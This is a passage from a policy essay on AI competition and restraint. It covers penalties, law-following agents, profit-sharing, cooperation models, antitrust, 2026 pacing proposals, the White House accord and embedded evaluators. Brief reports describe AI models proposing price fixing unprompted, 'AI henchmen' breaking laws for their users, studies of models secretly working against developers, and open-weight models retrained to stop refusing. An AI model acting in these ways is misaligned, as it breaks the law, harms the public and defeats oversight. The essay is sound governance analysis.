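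Sanctions are more likely to last if several independent parties can seek them, as the NAACP could under the Clean Air Act when Mississippi and the Justice Department sided with xAI. But under the three AI laws, only the state's attorney general can ask a court for the main penalties, and New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits. If an attorney general loses interest, or wants a developer to build its next data centre in the state, nobody else can enforce the law there. Having three states with similar laws helps a little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws together already amount to a national standard, since developers operate in all three states.

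Governments could also punish managers personally. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the managers who chose to break the law may have left with a fortune. None of the three AI laws penalises individual managers, but American accounting law does. Chief executives of listed companies have to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar rule could require an AI company's chief executive to certify that the company had followed its safety framework. Unlike a fine, a prison sentence doesn't become easier to bear as the company grows, but a president can pardon federal crimes. Presidents can't pardon state crimes, so state penalties would be harder to escape through political connections in Washington.

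A government could also collect the money in advance. A developer could deposit $1 billion before training a dangerous model and get it back, with interest, if auditors found no serious breach. The company couldn't use bankruptcy to avoid the penalty or spend the deposit to strengthen its lead. Someone would still have to decide whether a breach had happened, and a government friendly to the company could return the money anyway. But it would have to do so publicly, which is harder than quietly failing to bring a case.

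### AI agents that refuse to break the law

Breaking a law usually takes many people. Somebody has to download the pirated books or send the false report, and each of these people could refuse or tell the authorities. If AI agents do the work instead, a company may no longer need anyone's cooperation. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law out of loyalty to whoever instructs them.

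O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals involved translating a few laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, even though agents aren't legal persons.

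There are already signs that something like this is needed. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder gives a few instructions to a team of AI agents and leaves them alone. One agent copies material from websites, another looks for ideas in patents, and a third writes optimistic forecasts for investors. Each might break a law without the founder knowing, and it would be hard to hold the founder responsible. In the vending machine simulation described earlier, AI models proposed fixing prices without being asked.

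Law-following AI could take away much of a rule-breaker's head start. If AI agents do 90% of a company's work and refuse to help with an unlawful project, the company has only a tenth of its usual labour for it. This penalty takes effect immediately, without a court. It also increases as AI becomes more useful, whereas a fixed fine deters less as companies grow.

The proposal is hard to apply when the law is unclear, as it was for xAI's turbines. An agent that refused to help install them would have overruled the state regulator, but helping would have enabled what may have been a serious breach. Businesses won't want agents that refuse everything a court might forbid, yet a company with good lawyers can talk agents into almost anything if they accept any plausible legal argument. Limiting refusals to clear and serious crimes would make the agents more usable, but it wouldn't cover many of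 the shortcuts in this story, from taxi licences to air permits. A company could also split an unlawful project into tasks that each look innocent.

Some laws deserve to be broken, as even Hughes accepts for segregation laws. People have often broken the law to hide refugees or help slaves escape, and perfectly obedient agents would have refused to help them. People would still be free to act without the agents' help, and an agent that won't break a bad law doesn't have to help enforce it. In a democracy, agents that refused an unconstitutional order could stop a leader from seizing power, but a dictator who writes the laws can make almost any order legal. Kolt adds that AI agents may help write and interpret laws, including laws that apply to them. Obeying the law restrains agents less if they can influence its content.

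The hardest problem with law-following AI agents in a race is that a rival can remove the constraint. Anyone with enough skill can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and these models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that wants an agent to obey illegal orders could use one of them and accept somewhat weaker help. A frontier developer could train an agent without the constraint for its own use. Companies that kept law-following agents would then be at a disadvantage, just like companies that obey any other rule that slows them down. Governments would therefore still need penalties and a way to detect whose agents follow the law. Law-following agents could still help if most companies used them, because a rule-breaker would need to build or steal an agent without the constraint instead of just giving an order.

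### What heavy penalties could damage

A very large fine can discourage useful work that breaks no law. Suppose a lawful product would bring in $50 million, but there is a 2% chance that a court will misunderstand it and fine the company. With a fine of $300 million, the risk costs $6 million on average and the company goes ahead. With a fine of $3 billion, the risk costs $60 million and the company gives up the product. The danger is greatest when a law is vague, as laws on new technology often are.

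Legislators can reduce this danger by reserving the largest penalties for deliberate or hidden breaches. SB 53 already excuses an incorrect statement that a developer made in good faith and with good reason. Smaller fines can also deter as much if breaches are detected faster and more reliably. Penalties should be lower for companies that report their own breaches, or they will have a strong reason to hide them.

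Fines also fail to deter companies that can't pay them. A start-up with $200 million loses the same amount whether it owes $200 million or $3 billion, because it goes bankrupt either way. Shavell (1986) called this the judgment-proof problem. It is especially serious in a race, where a losing company may see a reckless shortcut as its only chance. Deposits, compulsory insurance, injunctions and prison sentences still work on these companies.

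The three state laws do little about small companies. A company that has trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million last year still has to report serious incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. The threshold is also based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue passed $500 million in January 2027 wouldn't count as large until 2028. By contrast, the EU can fine a company up to €15 million even if it has no revenue.

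Exempting small companies is partly a response to the complaint that regulation protects incumbents. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only about 0.01% of Anthropic's at its May run rate. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warns that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. His group's members include large technology companies that would also benefit from fewer rules, but fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

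The same arithmetic applies to fixed fines. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.002% of Anthropic's, so a flat maximum favours the largest developers far more than a percentage of revenue would. Governments could also charge for audits in proportion to revenue, and every state could accept the same good audit. Deposits are harder to make fair, because a dangerous model can do as much damage whether its maker is rich or poor. If deposits are based on the possible harm, only rich companies can afford to take part, but if they are based on what each company can afford, the poorest companies have the least to lose.

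## Could a smaller prize or joint restraint weaken the pressure?

Penalties and inspections make breaking a rule less attractive. Making winning less valuable, or losing less painful, can also weaken the pressure, because a head start then matters less. Competitors could agree to slow down together so that the careful ones don't fall behind. Most of these measures need the consent of someone who hopes to win.

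### Sharing what the winner earns

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. They suggested 1% of the world's economic output as one possible threshold. That is now more than $1 trillion a year, far more profit than any company has ever made in a year.

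In an earlier example, a company competing for a prize of 100 could expect to gain 10 from a breach, more than the expected penalty of 6.1. If it had promised to give away half of the prize, it could expect to gain only 5, less than the penalty. But the clause covers only profits above the threshold. If 20 of the 100 were above it, the company would give away 10 and could still expect to gain 9, more than the penalty. No AI developer is close to the threshold yet, so the clause would do little to discourage the kinds of shortcuts developers have taken so far.

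Sharing the money could also make losing less painful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this would reduce the enmity between teams. In the earlier example, where five teams don't know any team's capability, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 40% to zero. But money is only one reason to want to win. A company that expects its rival to misuse powerful AI won't slow down just because the rival has promised to share its profits.

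Each company has to sign the clause for itself. Signing costs little while such profits are unlikely, and it may please employees, customers and governments straight away. A company that isn't sure of winning also benefits if its rivals sign. A company confident of winning has less reason to sign, although it may prefer giving away some of the money to having an angry public demand all of it. The best time to collect signatures is therefore before any company has a clear lead. Even then, a company that earned enough to owe the money might have the power to avoid paying.

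Governments could make a similar bargain. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly such a bargain, since countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. An AI agreement might give other countries cheap access to the leader's models, or a share of the income, if they stayed out of the race.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two states, joint restraint was worth 4 to each, racing alone 5, a race between both 1, and holding back while the other raced 0. Now suppose a state that races alone has to give 1.5 to the other. Racing alone is then worth 3.5, and holding back while the other races is worth 1.5. Each state now does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

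The United States and China would both have to agree to share the prize. The likely winner might agree because a rival that expects a share has less reason to sabotage the winner's data centres. But no court could make the winner share, and some ways of sharing spread the danger. For example, India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing income or new medicines would be safer than sharing the most capable AI models.

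Runners-up in science are easier to protect, because a journal can do it without asking the winner. In 2018, *PLOS Biology* announced that it would consider papers from scientists whose rivals had published the same finding up to six months earlier. Its editors argued that the second paper is valuable because it independently confirms the first. Most scientists don't know whether they will finish first, so even a likely winner might welcome this protection.

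The six-month limit doesn't help a team that is a year behind, and hiring committees can still favour whoever published first. Hill and Stein found that scientists greatly overestimate what they lose by coming second, so the policy might do more to reassure them than to change their prospects. But if they rush out of fear, reassurance could be enough to slow them down.

### When is it safe to hold back?

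Companies can't rely on an editor to protect them if they finish second, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) considers how they could protect each other. It defines cooperation as each company continuing to spend enough on safety because it expects the others to do the same. The companies can still compete on everything else.

The three researchers, who all worked with OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

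- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- All of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last four conditions determine how much trust is necessary. Suppose two companies each earn 6 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 8. Each company then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. The table shows what happens if the payoffs change, with each change added to the ones above it. The numbers are illustrative.

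| Change | How likely the rival must be to cooperate before cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | Cooperation never pays |
| A fine cuts the gain from cheating a careful rival from 8 to 4 | More than 50% |
| A careful company with a careless rival earns 1 instead of 0 | More than 33% |
| Two careless companies earn 1.5 each instead of 2 | More than 20% |
| Two careful companies earn 7 each instead of 6 | More than 14% |

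Governments and customers can bring about many of these changes. Courts can make careless companies pay for the harm they cause, and buyers can pay more for safer products. Askell and colleagues also suggest rewarding careful companies with early access to the newest chips. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market sooner, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability are the most plausible reason.

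Companies can build trust by letting outsiders see more of what they do. Askell and colleagues recommend doing this in small steps, with each company revealing a little more as its rivals do the same. A rival then has little to gain by cheating at any single step. But trust can also break down, because a company that sees its rival becoming more suspicious has reason to do the same.

Industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear power companies set up an organisation that inspects their plants, and Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. This may be because the nuclear organisation has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

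Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have a strong first-mover advantage, in which case companies would have less reason to race to the bottom. They add that cooperation is harder when the leaders are close together, because a small shortcut can change who is ahead. The short leads on Epoch AI's index could therefore make cooperation difficult even if each lead is worth little.

### Slowing down careless rivals or helping careful ones

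Competitors can also try to change each other's behaviour. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which each competitor either takes precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money, and a competitor that ignores them develops its technology s times as fast. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and competitors that finish together share it. But a winner that ignored precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Over time, competitors copy whoever is doing better.

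The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is. If everyone ignores precautions, the prize arrives s times as fast, but winners keep it only if they avoid disaster. When the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, competitors are better off if everyone is careful once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. But a careless competitor always beats a careful one to the prize, so carelessness still spreads whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s). The table shows the results for s = 1.5.

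| Risk of disaster for a careless winner | Better for the competitors as a group | What competitors end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignoring precautions | Ignoring precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Ignoring precautions |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions |

Only the middle range needs intervention. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by copying each other's last move, but this doesn't help here because the prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way.

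Han and colleagues therefore let careful competitors punish careless ones by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. A company might do this by reporting a rival to the authorities or refusing to work with it. In the middle range, punishment generally reduces carelessness, even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. In the extreme case, punishment stops both competitors, so neither wins the prize, but carelessness no longer spreads anywhere in the middle range.

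Alternatively, careful competitors can help each other move faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. This usually reduces carelessness less than punishment does, because companies that accept help without giving any do better than the helpers. Helping works better than punishment only if it slows the helper a lot and speeds up the other company by much more.

When the risk is low, effective punishment causes over-regulation. Competitors take precautions that the risk doesn't justify, and society gets a useful technology later. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues therefore think that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may work better when the risk is clearly high.

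However, a disaster in this model hurts only the careless competitor. An AI system that helped someone spread a disease would mostly hurt people who weren't in the race. If the model included that harm, precautions would be worth taking even when the risk was lower, and some of the regulation now classed as excessive would be sensible.

### Promises that competitors choose to make

Regulators often don't know how risky a new technology is until people are already using it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before a race begins, two competitors can promise each other to take precautions, and the promise counts only if both make it. If one breaks it, the other competitor or an outside institution can slow the violator down. A competitor that never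 promised can ignore precautions without punishment.

In the main version of the model, refusing to commit to being careful doesn't bring an easy victory. Competitors who offer to commit are careful only if the other side commits too. If it refuses, they race as fast as it does.

At low risk, most competitors openly refuse to promise to be careful, and they ignore precautions, which is best for the group. At the lower end of the middle range of risk, competitors do best if they make the promise and punish those who break it. At higher risks, most are careful without promising. The promises therefore reduce carelessness where it is harmful, without the over-regulation that comes from punishing everyone. If the punishment is weak, though, some competitors promise to be careful and then cheat.

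Anthropic's old pledge to pause didn't depend on a rival's promise and carried no agreed penalty. Promises with both features are harder to arrange than the model suggests, because it matches competitors in pairs. In a field of six companies, one refusal could send the other five back to racing. Regulators would also have to let companies that refused to commit take dangerous shortcuts without punishment.

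Han and colleagues think that ordinary contracts could enforce these promises, while the Windfall Clause would need substantial new legal arrangements. But a contract between two companies to develop their products more slowly may itself be illegal.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Companies that agree to sell less can charge more, and an agreement to delay new products can also hurt customers. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled the case that year without admitting they had broken the law.

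Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. If AI developers agreed to delay their best models for six months, they could expect a court to reject a safety defense for the same reason.

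A company can legally pause on its own and hope that others follow. Companies can also ask the government to slow them all down, and they can work together on safety research if this doesn't reduce competition, a condition Askell and colleagues attach to their proposal for joint research. For a binding slowdown, companies would probably need Congress to require it or exempt them from antitrust law.

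A government order would solve the legal problem but could still protect the leading companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation to slow AI development would help Anthropic because new companies couldn't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company that is winning decide how the industry should slow down.

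Both critics have a point about Amodei's interests, but a proposal that benefits a company can also be good for the public. What a slowdown would restrict matters more than those interests. Developers could still compete on price if they all had to finish the same safety tests before training a more capable model, but a limit on how many companies could train such models would protect the incumbents, even if they had never asked for it.

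### The proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed it, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

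The letter's signatories want to make a slowdown possible in case the world needs one. They don't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) explains that making a slowdown possible requires a way to verify it and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification would address the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company may keep racing because it can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

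Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12 and called for slower progress. He wrote that even more spending on safety wouldn't be enough unless AI models also improved more slowly, so that risk prevention could keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
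2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government involvement where necessary.
3. Democratic countries seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the proposal and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk endorsed it too, but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Under Musk's version, a company could keep racing internally, including by using its best models for AI research.

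Zuckerberg implied that a joint slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay a model. But a company is less likely to hold back alone if it expects a rival to release the same capability next month.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right about the prize, a slowdown limited to American companies could let Chinese developers win it, since they are not far behind. But the same belief gives China a reason to race. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The third step would therefore face opposition from both sides.

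On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

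The one-page accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

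None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, and Zuckerberg praised the accord as a significant positive step.

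### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has gone furthest with outside evaluators. In October, it gave six researchers from METR company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

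These terms came after a dispute over what evaluators could publish. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over this, according to sources quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

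Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR. It also chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that a group of evaluators had argued against combining such evaluation work with other significant business.

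On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

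In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they aren't getting the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise. If Mowshowitz is right, having these weaker joint commitments to point to may have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of what Altman promised.

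Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which republishes a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

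By early December, the accord had produced mainly deadlines. On December 3, officials met with the companies that had signed it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance.

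The second and third of Amodei's steps depend on governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes principles for AI legislation, but they would not bind anyone unless Congress passed a law. The evaluator METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in a later slowdown it might be able to confirm to each that the other had stopped. Both companies would first have to let METR check all their large training runs and report the results to the other.

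### A single authorised project

If companies can't agree to slow down, a government could allow only one project to develop the most advanced AI. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

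A project without rivals could spend an extra year on safety tests without being overtaken, and inspectors would have only one developer to watch. The estimates from Chile also suggest that removing competition can improve compliance, since they imply that cars would pollute less if each market had a single inspection company. But a Chilean inspection company can't set its own prices, and the government can replace it. The only developer of the world's most capable AI might become more powerful than the officials meant to supervise it.

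Competition also helps keep developers honest. Customers can leave a company that misleads them, employees can take their skills to a rival, and researchers can compare one company's models with another's. If there were only one project and it hid a dangerous fault, fewer people would be able to notice. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively argued against merging Western AI projects into one, largely because a merger would concentrate power.

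A national project wouldn't remove foreign rivals. If China felt threatened by an American project, as Katzke and Futerman expect, the race between countries could become more dangerous even as the race between companies ended. A joint American and Chinese project would avoid this, but two governments that trusted each other enough to build one could probably agree to slow down without it. Even announcing a national project could speed up the race at first, because every company would want the government to choose it.

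Askell and colleagues report that in 2018 OpenAI voluntarily promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A company that was likely to lose the race would then have no reason to take desperate risks. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved its help, and a company that distrusts its rivals could refuse to help them.

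A government could reduce the concentration of power by dividing control of the project. It could require courts and legislators to approve the most dangerous uses, share the right to stop the project with other countries, and let independent companies sell services based on the project's models. The government would have to set these limits before the project succeeded, because afterwards the people in charge might be strong enough to ignore them.
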